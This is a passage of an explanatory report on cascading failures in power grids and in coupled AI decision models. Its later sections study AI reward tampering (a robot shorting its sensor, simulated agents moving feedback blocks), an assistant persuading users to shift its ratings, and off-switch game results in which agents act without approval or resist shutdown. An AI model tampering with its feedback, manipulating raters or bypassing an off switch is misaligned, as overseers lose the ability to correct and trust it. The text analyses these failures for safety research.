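Testing single components doesn't measure *k*, the average number of further failures each failure causes. An engineer can learn exactly how often each line fails, and so how often cascades begin, without learning how far they spread. Even watching what happens immediately after a failure gives only weak evidence of *k*. Grids with *k* at 0.9 and 0.99 look much alike on most days, since about four in ten failures cause no others in either grid, but the average cascade is ten times larger when *k* is 0.99.

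The model's main weakness is that it keeps *k* constant. On a grid that meets the N-1 rule, the first failure should rarely cause a second, but each further loss leaves less spare capacity, so *k* rises. Northern Ohio was much more fragile at 4:05 p.m. than at 3:05 p.m., even though the equipment and the rule were the same.

Analysts can estimate *k* from past outages by grouping those that follow closely on one another into rounds and comparing the size of each round with the one before. In *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), Dobson, Carreras, Newman and a colleague used a utility's routine outage records to reconstruct its network and measure how cascades spread across it. Modellers can check their simulations against such measurements. But the records come from the grid as it was, and may be a poor guide to a day with unusual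 demand or new kinds of equipment.

### Why very large blackouts are not rarer

In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras, Newman and Vickie Lynch found that blackout sizes in data from several countries had a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a blackout falls only slowly as its size increases. The pattern was close to a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the probability by about the same amount. If components failed independently, the probability would fall much faster, and a blackout ten times larger than usual would be extraordinarily rare.

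When *k* equals 1, the branching model produces a power law in which the chance of at least *s* failures is roughly proportional to 1/√*s*. Multiplying *s* by 100 therefore makes such a cascade only 10 times rarer. If damage grows in proportion to the number of failures, rare large cascades account for most of the expected damage. Real blackouts follow a somewhat different curve, but a planner who looks only at frequent small blackouts could still miss much of the risk.

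Other models that include load give a similar result. In the family of models examined in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), an initial disturbance adds load to every line. Lines without enough spare capacity fail and add load to the rest. Blackout sizes follow a power law at a critical level of loading, where the cascade behaves much like a branching process with *k* equal to 1.

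It is harder to explain why real grids should be near that level. Dobson and his co-authors proposed that growing demand and pressure to use equipment fully reduce spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades, and the cycle repeats. In their simulations, some measures that prevented small blackouts eventually made large ones more likely, partly because fewer small failures meant fewer upgrades. But *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) objects that it is unclear how a grid would drive itself to the critical point. The evidence for the heavy tail is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

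### Including the wrong interactions

A model can include connections between parts and still omit the ones that matter. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it, in which each point in one network depends on a point in the other. If a point fails, its partner fails too. Any point cut off from the main part of its own network also fails, which can disable more partners and continue the cascade.

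In a single random network whose points have four connections each on average, a large connected part survives until about 75% of the points have been removed at random. When two such networks depend on each other, removing about 39% of the points in one destroys the large connected part of both. The two networks also collapse abruptly, whereas the connected part of a single network shrinks gradually. The paper illustrates this with a blackout in Italy in September 2003, in which failures of power stations and communication equipment reinforced each other.

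This is a strong argument against studying either network alone, but the model's rule for failure describes electricity poorly. A part of a grid cut off from the rest can keep working if it has its own generators. A line can also fail from overload while it is still connected to the rest of the grid. Physical laws determine how power spreads over all available paths, so a failure can overload a distant line and spare a neighbouring one.

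Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack measured how much such differences matter in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each simulation, they calculated two measures from the map of connections alone and compared them with the blackout size from a model that calculated power flows. The map-based measures and blackout size showed some of the same broad trends, but they were only mildly correlated in individual simulations and differed on which attacks did the most damage. Someone using only the map to decide which substations to protect could therefore choose the wrong ones.

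The study shows that a map of connections is not enough to predict blackouts on a real grid. It did not test Buldyrev's model of paired networks, so it leaves open whether dependence between networks is dangerous, and its own simulation was also simplified. The Iberian blackout is another reason to be cautious about simplified models, because the failures spread through rising voltage, which a model that tracked only overloaded lines would have left out.

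### When data centres disconnect together

Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station. They paid less attention to the sudden loss of demand, because factories and homes seldom stop using electricity all at once. Data centres can stop all at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes an early large case in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

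On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a power line in Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried repeatedly to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so the attempts produced six brief faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection equipment handled each fault correctly in less than a tenth of a second.

Each fault also made the voltage dip, and data centres respond to dips by switching to batteries or generators. Many also had a rule for repeated dips, typically that three within a minute moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, without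 the utility disconnecting any of it.

Nothing in this sequence malfunctioned after the original fault. The line reconnected as its owner intended, and the data centres protected their computers. Like the selling program in the 2010 market crash, each rule was reasonable on its own but caused trouble when combined with the others. The fault was also a shared cause, since similar sites received the same signal and followed similar rules. POWER Magazine attributes this similarity to developers copying standard designs from one site to the next. An N-1 study of the line would have found that the grid could manage without it, but would not have modelled the simultaneous loss of 1,500 MW of demand unless someone had thought to include it.

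The grid coped easily in 2024, when operators only had to lower a moderately high voltage. A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected after a mechanical failure took a line out of service. This raised the voltage, and a second group using 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history, and its operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

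When the second group disconnected, a shared-cause failure became a short cascade. It spread through rising voltage, as in Spain, but here customers disconnected rather than generators. About 0.37 MW disconnected in the second group for each megawatt in the first. One event is not enough to estimate *k*, and the ratio could be higher with more data centres in the area or less equipment available to absorb reactive power.

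Regulators have moved from advice towards binding rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC issued recommendations in September 2025 and found from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks. In May 2026 it issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a list of seven measures that were not mandatory, although companies had to report what they had done. One measure was to identify plausible events in which many data centres would disconnect together and add them to planning studies. This extends the N-1 approach by treating the loss of a group of customers as a single failure.

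On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) cites several disturbances that data centres and similar customers had caused or worsened. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC sent proposals to FERC in November. The drafts NERC (2026) had published for comment covered data for planning studies, communication with grid operators, and coordination of protection equipment.

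This first set of standards does not specify which dips and surges a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027, and in September 2026 PJM (2026) proposed its own connection rules. The new standards would also apply only to sites of at least 50 MW, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). Thirty 49 MW sites would therefore be exempt, but if they shared the same settings, they could disconnect nearly as much demand as Virginia lost in July 2024.

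## What does a decision model lose when it treats coupled problems as separate?

Designers of AI agents, like grid planners, have to choose which connections to include in a model. A single model of all the agents soon becomes too large to solve, but modeling each agent separately leaves out their interactions. Computer scientists have worked out when separate models give the right answer and, in some cases, how large their errors can be.

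### From one agent to several

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). For a charger that serves an electric van, the state could be the battery level, the actions could be charging and waiting, and the reward could be the van's usefulness minus the cost of electricity.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by *g*ᵗ. The discount factor *g* is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 for *g* = 0.9 and 100 for *g* = 0.99.

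With *n* agents, the state becomes a list of local states and the action a list of local actions. The agents have independent transitions if the joint transition probability is a product with one factor per agent:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*₁(*s*₁′ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × *P*₂(*s*₂′ | *s*₂, *a*₂) × … × *P*ₙ(*s*ₙ′ | *s*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

When a decision model treats agents' transitions as independent, each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid. A robot's move may fail at random, but neither robot affects where the other ends up. If they push the same obstacle from opposite sides, their transitions are no longer independent, because the result for each depends on what the other does.

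The formula applies only after the agents have chosen their actions. If one robot can see the other and follows it, their positions become correlated even though the formula still holds at every step.

### What independence buys

When each agent sees only part of the system, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) explains that the problem falls into the easier class NP if transitions and observations are both independent. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer.

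Independence mainly reduces what each agent has to remember. In the general problem, an agent's past observations may contain clues about the others, so its policy needs an instruction for every possible history. An agent that could observe any of 100 things at each step could have any of 10²⁰ histories after ten steps. Dibangoye and colleagues proved that with independent transitions and observations, the best policy depends only on the agent's current local state, so 100 instructions per step are enough. Their algorithm solved problems with up to 10 agents, while earlier exact methods for this class could handle at most two.

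The robots still can't plan separately, because their reward for meeting depends on both of them. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, the problem splits into *n* ordinary MDPs if the agents' observations are also independent and together reveal the whole state, and the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards. The last condition often fails in safety problems. For example, the two clerks who can open a safe only together cause a loss that neither clerk's own reward would include.

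### Parts linked only by a shared limit

Many systems have parts that change independently but share a limited resource. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) defines a weakly coupled Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of *N* smaller MDPs with independent transitions, whose combined actions must stay within one or more budgets at every step. A hospital sharing a few nurses among many patients has roughly this form.

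*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) says that only the shared limits prevent such a problem from being solved as separate processes. They are a serious obstacle, since *Computation and Communication Co-scheduling for Multi-Task Remote Inference* (2025) notes that weakly coupled MDPs are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

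A common shortcut is to put a price on the resource. Each part then solves its own problem with that price included, and the planner adjusts the price until average use fits the budget. This works well when there are many similar parts, because random variations in their demand largely cancel out. For *N* identical parts, *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* shows that the shortfall from the best average reward can shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. But Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, cite a 2008 result by Adelman and Mersereau that the error from such pricing can be arbitrarily large in general.

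The variations cancel only if they are independent. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) models a ride-hailing service whose drivers move independently given the state of the platform, which includes the queue of waiting customers and the current price multiplier. A sudden rush of customers affects all the drivers at once, so a model that left out the platform would miss a shared cause.

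### Two safe policies that break a limit together

Suppose two van chargers share a circuit with a limit of 10 kilowatts (kW), and each draws 6 kW when it is on. Each battery's level depends only on its own charger, so the transitions are independent. Neither charger can exceed the limit alone, whatever policy it follows. But if both are on, they draw 12 kW and trip the breaker.

If each charger runs in 10% of hours, chosen independently at random, they run together in 1% of hours. If both wait for the same cheap hours, they run together in 10%. Average demand is 1.2 kW in either case, far below the limit, so a planner who enforced the limit only on average would see no problem. Testing each charger alone would not reveal the problem either.

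A coordinator could prevent the overload by tossing a coin every hour to decide which charger runs. The chargers would then be strongly coupled, since one runs exactly when the other does not. Chen and Peng use an example of this kind to show that the value of the pair can still be the exact sum of two values calculated separately, because each charger, considered alone, runs at random half the time.

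They prove that the value splits in this way, whatever the individual rewards are, if and only if the joint transition probabilities have the form

*P* = *x*₁(*A*₁ × *B*₁) + *x*₂(*A*₂ × *B*₂) + …,

where each *A* describes possible transitions of the first agent, each *B* those of the second, and the weights *x* add up to 1. With the coin, *P* is half "first on, second off" and half "first off, second on". If the coordinator instead chose the emptier battery, each charger's future would depend on the other's battery level, and *P* would no longer have this form.

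This result assumes that the total reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. A penalty for tripping the breaker depends on both chargers, so it is not part of either one's reward. The separate values could be exactly correct for electricity bills and van use while leaving out the overload.

### How small coupling errors add up

Suppose separate models describe a coupled system almost correctly, misplacing at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step. For example, if a model gives a certain next state a probability of 100% when the true figure is 99.99%, ε is 0.0001. A standard result called the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate and improve, limits the resulting error in a policy's value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

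*g*ε / (1 − *g*)².

The factor 1/(1 − *g*) appears twice because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − *g*). The table applies the lemma to a coupling error of ε = 0.0001. Its last column gives the exact worst case that Lobel and Parr derived.

| Discount factor *g* | Largest possible value | Error allowed by the lemma | As a share of the largest value | Exact worst case, as a share |
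|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 99.99% | 50% |

Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the error 110 times larger, but the largest possible value also grows tenfold, so the error as a share of that value grows only 11 times. At *g* = 0.9999 the lemma is almost useless because it counts probability that has already gone astray as going astray again. The exact worst case avoids this double counting, but a coupling error of one in 10,000 can still remove half the value at this *g*.

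Small errors from ignoring coupling are most serious when their effects are permanent or hard to undo. Suppose the separate model predicts a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the real system has a 0.01% chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. At *g* = 0.99, the model overestimates the total discounted reward by about 0.98. If the system recovered after one step, the overestimate would be only about 0.01.

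Agents can make further errors when they use separate models to choose or learn their policies. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the wrong model can fall short of the true best by up to twice the error for a fixed policy. For two agents that learn values only from their own experience and whose rewards total at most 1, Chen and Peng prove an error bound of 4*g*ε/(1 − *g*)², where ε measures how far the joint transitions are from the nearest ones that split exactly.

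The result is better for a common type of policy that gives each agent a priority score based on its own state and serves the highest scores first. Chen and Peng prove that the total error then grows no faster than √*N*, so the error per agent shrinks as the system grows. This helps explain why ride-hailing companies such as DiDi and Lyft have had success with values learned separately for each driver.

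Some authors use "weakly coupled" for a different structure. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 1998) applies it to a single agent's problem that divides into regions joined by only a few states, like rooms joined by doors. If the policies prepared for each region have a one-step value error of at most ε, the combined policy's value is within ε/(1 − *g*) of the best. This bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − *g*) because ε already measures lost value rather than misplaced probability.

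### Average reward and rare disasters

The figures in the table assume that the loss at any single step is at most 1. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for rewards of any size, in which the bound is multiplied by the largest possible reward. The bound scales the same way with losses, so if the worst loss is a million times larger, the bound allows a million times more error.

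Suppose the permanent slip in the example above also causes damage worth 1,000,000. At *g* = 0.99, the expected discounted damage is about 9,800, or 98 times the largest value ordinary rewards could reach. An analyst who counted only ordinary rewards would correctly report an error of less than 1% but miss nearly all the harm.

Discounting can also hide disasters that come late. At *g* = 0.99, damage 1,000 steps from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same damage today.

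Bounding the probability of disaster directly is often clearer. If a disaster is permanent, Lobel and Parr's argument implies that the true and modelled probabilities that it has happened by step *T* differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 1% after 100 steps and 63% after 10,000. A team that needed to keep the risk below one in a million would learn almost nothing from a separate model with this coupling error, even if the model predicted average reward very well.

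### A bound for fleets that interact weakly

In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for a large class of cooperative problems, such as sending delivery vehicles to customers. Their method first learns the cost for one vehicle to reach each possible destination, then assigns vehicles to destinations to minimize the total cost. This avoids learning a joint policy for the fleet.

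If the vehicles affect each other slightly, for example through congestion, the method's average cost per vehicle exceeds that of the best joint policy by at most

sum of (*L* × *D*) + 2 × sum of (*c* + *L* × *m*),

where both sums run over the time steps. *L* is the most that the remaining cost can rise for each unit of distance a vehicle is displaced. *D* measures how far apart random events can push two vehicles that start from the same position and take the same action. The effects of interaction are *m*, the furthest that the other vehicles can displace one vehicle in a step, and *c*, the most that they can change the expected cost of the step.

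Suppose a trip has 100 steps, congestion displaces a vehicle by at most 0.01 blocks per step, and each block of displacement adds at most one minute to the remaining trip. If congestion has no other effect on travel time, interactions add at most 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 minutes to the bound. But if random delays separate two such vehicles by 0.5 blocks per step on average, the first sum in the bound adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 minutes. That sum remains even without interaction, because calculating separately fixes each vehicle's destination before the delays are known, while the best joint policy can reassign vehicles afterwards.

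The guarantee can therefore be loose even when coupling is weak, and Pezzetti and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight in general. In a simulation of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, the method was trained with 20 vehicles and reduced travel times by 15–21% compared with planned shortest routes, for fleets of 1 to 100 vehicles. This is evidence that planning separately can work well in practice, but it does not test how close the guaranteed bound is to the true loss.

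The bound covers gradual effects such as congestion and queues. It excludes hard limits on capacity and rules against collisions, because these change which actions the vehicles can take. It would therefore not cover the two chargers on one circuit, or many of the interactions that matter most for safety.

### Decoupled feedback: independence by design

Researchers also use "decoupled" to describe training an agent with feedback about states or actions other than the ones it is currently in or taking. This separation is deliberate and is meant to stop the agent from learning to tamper with its own scores.

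*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies MDPs in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum score. If the robot observes the shower's reward only while standing there, it can't tell whether the shower is valuable or the sensor is wrong.

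They proved that if there are no limits on the corruption, no agent can guarantee a good result. In the worst case, every agent falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst agent does. Their positive results therefore assume that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that only a limited number of others are corrupt. In decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent receives feedback about states other than the one it is in, so it could learn about the shower while standing in a room where the sensor works.

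*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies this idea to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose an agent can work or tamper. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent then receives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to every rating. Its ratings then average 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering, so it learns to work. The added amount is the same for both questions, so it doesn't change which action is rated higher.

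The proof depends on tampering affecting all ratings equally. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, those ratings would average 5 and ratings of working would stay at 1, so the agent would again learn to tamper. Designers can't guarantee an equal effect, although they can guarantee that the two actions are drawn independently. For example, an assistant that gradually persuaded its user to prefer short answers would raise only the ratings of short answers. The method also assumes that the supervisor can accurately judge an action's long-term consequences.

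Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could move the blocks that recorded their feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
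| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing rewards with approval and training the agent to consider only the next rating, which removed its incentive to prepare for later tampering. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by half to two-thirds. The supervisor was a program already trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test what happens when approval is inaccurate.

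Later direct tests of decoupled approval are hard to find. *MONA* (2025) cites the 2020 method and proposes a related one that combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. This newer method resembles the part of the 2020 method that produced most of the improvement more than it resembles the independently drawn questions.

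## Do safety properties of single agents carry over to groups of agents?

Developers want agents to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. In a simple model, an agent that is unsure what people want has good reason to allow this. But that reason can disappear when a second agent is present. Corrigibility is therefore not compositional, since a group of agents can lack it even if each would be corrigible alone.

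### Why a single agent might wait for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either approve it or switch the agent off. The agent aims to maximise value for that person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth 0.

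Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits, a person who always chooses correctly will approve the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. But if the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the agent does better to act.

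To model people between these extremes, they assumed that a person approves an action worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where β measures the person's irrationality. At β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Suppose also that the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

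|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

For σ² = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. At μ = 0.48, waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48, so the agent waits. At μ = 0.6 it acts without asking, and at μ = −0.6 it switches itself off. If the person is more erratic, with β = 2, the agent waits only if μ is between −0.25 and 0.25, so at μ = 0.48 it now acts without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

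The result depends on other conditions too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and this type of human error typically unrealistic, and derives the agent's choice for arbitrary beliefs and errors. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's finding that an agent with mistaken starting beliefs about the person's values or rationality can resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their agent can learn about the action's value only from the person. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

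### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several agents that choose simultaneously. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. Their definition for groups uses Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

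In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each cell of the table shows system 1's payoff, then system 2's.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

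If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting, 4 by acting and 0 by switching off, so it waits. The table is symmetric, so system 2 also waits when system 1 is off, and both systems are individually corrigible. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The outcome where both systems act is therefore an equilibrium, and the group fails the test.

It is also an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and each then gets twice as much as when both act. If system 1 expects system 2 to act with probability *p*, acting is worth 4 − *p* and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*, so waiting is better unless *p* exceeds two-thirds. A system that acts while its rival waits gets more than the rival, but it gets 4 instead of the 6 it would have got by waiting too. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that developers would make cautious assumptions about an adversary, which would push both systems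 towards acting. With these payoffs, however, the developers would have to be quite pessimistic.

The verdict on this group therefore depends on requiring good behaviour in every equilibrium. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had set a similar standard for two agents that can ask a person for supervision. It calls a game corrigible only if the game's only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. The standard makes sense for a guarantee because the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, but a group that fails it may still behave well in practice.

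Agrawal and colleagues also say that the cable example illustrates their framework but is not a direct instance of it. The two nations in the example have separate interests, while the agents in the framework all serve one person and receive the same actual payoff, although they may disagree about what it will be.

### A game whose only equilibrium is bad

The paper's published version replaces the cable example with one that fits the framework. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. Campaign 1 is worth *u*₁ if it runs alone, and campaign 2 is worth *u*₂ if it runs alone. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses with irrationality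 β = 1.

Each payoff in the next table is an average according to that agent's own beliefs.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are again individually corrigible, because when the other is off, each gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting. But agent 2 never gains by switching off. With that option ruled out, agent 1 does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts or waits, and agent 2's best reply is to act too. Both acting is therefore the only equilibrium, even if the agents can randomize. Yet each agent's expected payoff would be higher, at about 0.4, if both waited.

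Agent 1 acts because waiting would let the manager choose to run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. This is a risk only because the manager makes mistakes. A perfectly rational manager would always pick the best option, and waiting never removes any of the manager's options, so waiting would be at least as good for both agents as acting or switching off, however the values of the two campaigns combined.

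The example also requires the agents to keep disagreeing, even though each knows that the other has the opposite view of the two campaigns. If they averaged their estimates, both would expect each campaign to be worth 0, and each would prefer to wait even if the other acted. Agrawal and colleagues treat beliefs as fixed and leave open how learning would affect the result.

### Which combinations preserve deference

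If the value of both actions together is *u*₁ + *u*₂, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for any beliefs with well-defined averages, and the argument extends to any number of agents. The proof works because the person's choice among four options (both actions, either one, or neither) splits into two separate choices. The probability of approving both actions is the probability of approving the first times the probability of approving the second. Whatever one agent does then adds the same amount to each of the other's options, so it cannot change which option is best.

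If the values don't simply add up, what matters is an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes once the other agent's action is going ahead. Agrawal and colleagues showed that an agent will wait while the other acts exactly when it would wait in a single-agent game whose action had that value. For agent 1 in the advertising example, the marginal contribution is

(0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂.

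Its mean is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. If the two values are independent in the agent's belief, its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The mean exceeds the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 acts. Agent 1 would wait while agent 2 acts only if it expected campaign 2 to be worth at least 0.08. Its opinion of campaign 2 can therefore affect its decision, but not when agent 2 is off.

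A small bonus for acting together can end deference. Suppose the joint value is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.15, and each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, with a variance of 1 and β = 1. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If one agent acts, the other's action adds an expected 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts too, and both acting is an equilibrium.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because any constant bonus or penalty, however small, will change the choice of some agent close to the limit. This is true of the general guarantee, but an agent that clearly prefers waiting has some margin. The agents in this example would still wait with a bonus of 0.05. A designer who could bound the interaction between two actions could therefore still rely on sufficiently uncertain agents to wait.

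The paper's definition also counts an agent as incorrigible if it switches itself off without asking. The paper plots one set of cases in which each agent expects the two campaigns to be equally good. In every equilibrium there except mutual waiting, at least one agent switches itself off, but no agent acts without permission. The firm may lose a good campaign this way, but no agent has bypassed the manager.

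### Harmless capabilities that combine

Safety can also fail in a group when no agent acts strategically or holds a mistaken belief. Spera gives an example of two agents whose capabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock a forbidden capability *f*, although neither agent responds to the other. This example alone proves Spera's theorem that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one.

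Spera calls the example minimal because no smaller one would work. It needs at least three capabilities, a different one for each of the two agents and a third that is forbidden. It also needs a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, each capability the group reached would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and the agent that held it could have reached the same result alone.

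For the same reason, a map of pairwise links cannot represent the danger. An arrow from *u*₁ to *f* on this map means *u*₁ is sufficient for *f*. Drawing that arrow would wrongly mark the first agent as unsafe, but a map with no arrow to *f* from either *u*₁ or *u*₂ would wrongly mark the pair as safe. Spera grants that one could add an artificial point meaning "both *u*₁ and *u*₂", but that point would not be a capability of the system.

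Testing agents in pairs is different from checking pairwise links, and running these two agents together could reveal the problem. But if *f* needed three capabilities, each held by a different agent, every pair would pass the test. Testing every larger group soon becomes impractical, as it does with the components of a power grid.

An analyst who knows all the rules can easily check a group by pooling the agents' capabilities and applying the rules until they yield no new capabilities. The theorem therefore still allows a group to be certified, but not by certifying each agent separately and assuming that the certificates combine. Finding the rules is harder, because an unknown combination will be missing from any diagram.

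The underlying logic is old, as *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) acknowledges when it translates the framework into rules of the form "if *u*₁ and *u*₂, then *f*." The original paper wrongly claims that gaining capabilities has diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the paper's own example, adding *u*₂ to an empty set yields one capability, but adding it to {*u*₁} yields two, *u*₂ and *f*. The theorem still holds, but the paper's guarantee for a method of choosing capabilities one at a time depends on the false claim.

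Rules with several prerequisites seem to be common. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, taken from two public benchmarks. An automated rule identified many of these dependencies, and the tasks were ordinary. Analysts should probably expect joint prerequisites, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to something dangerous.

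### How properties can compose

Software engineers can often verify the parts of a program separately, even when the parts affect each other. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they write down what each part needs from the others and check that the others provide it. To show that components *M*₁ and *M*₂ together have a property *P*, an engineer chooses an assumption *A* and proves two things:

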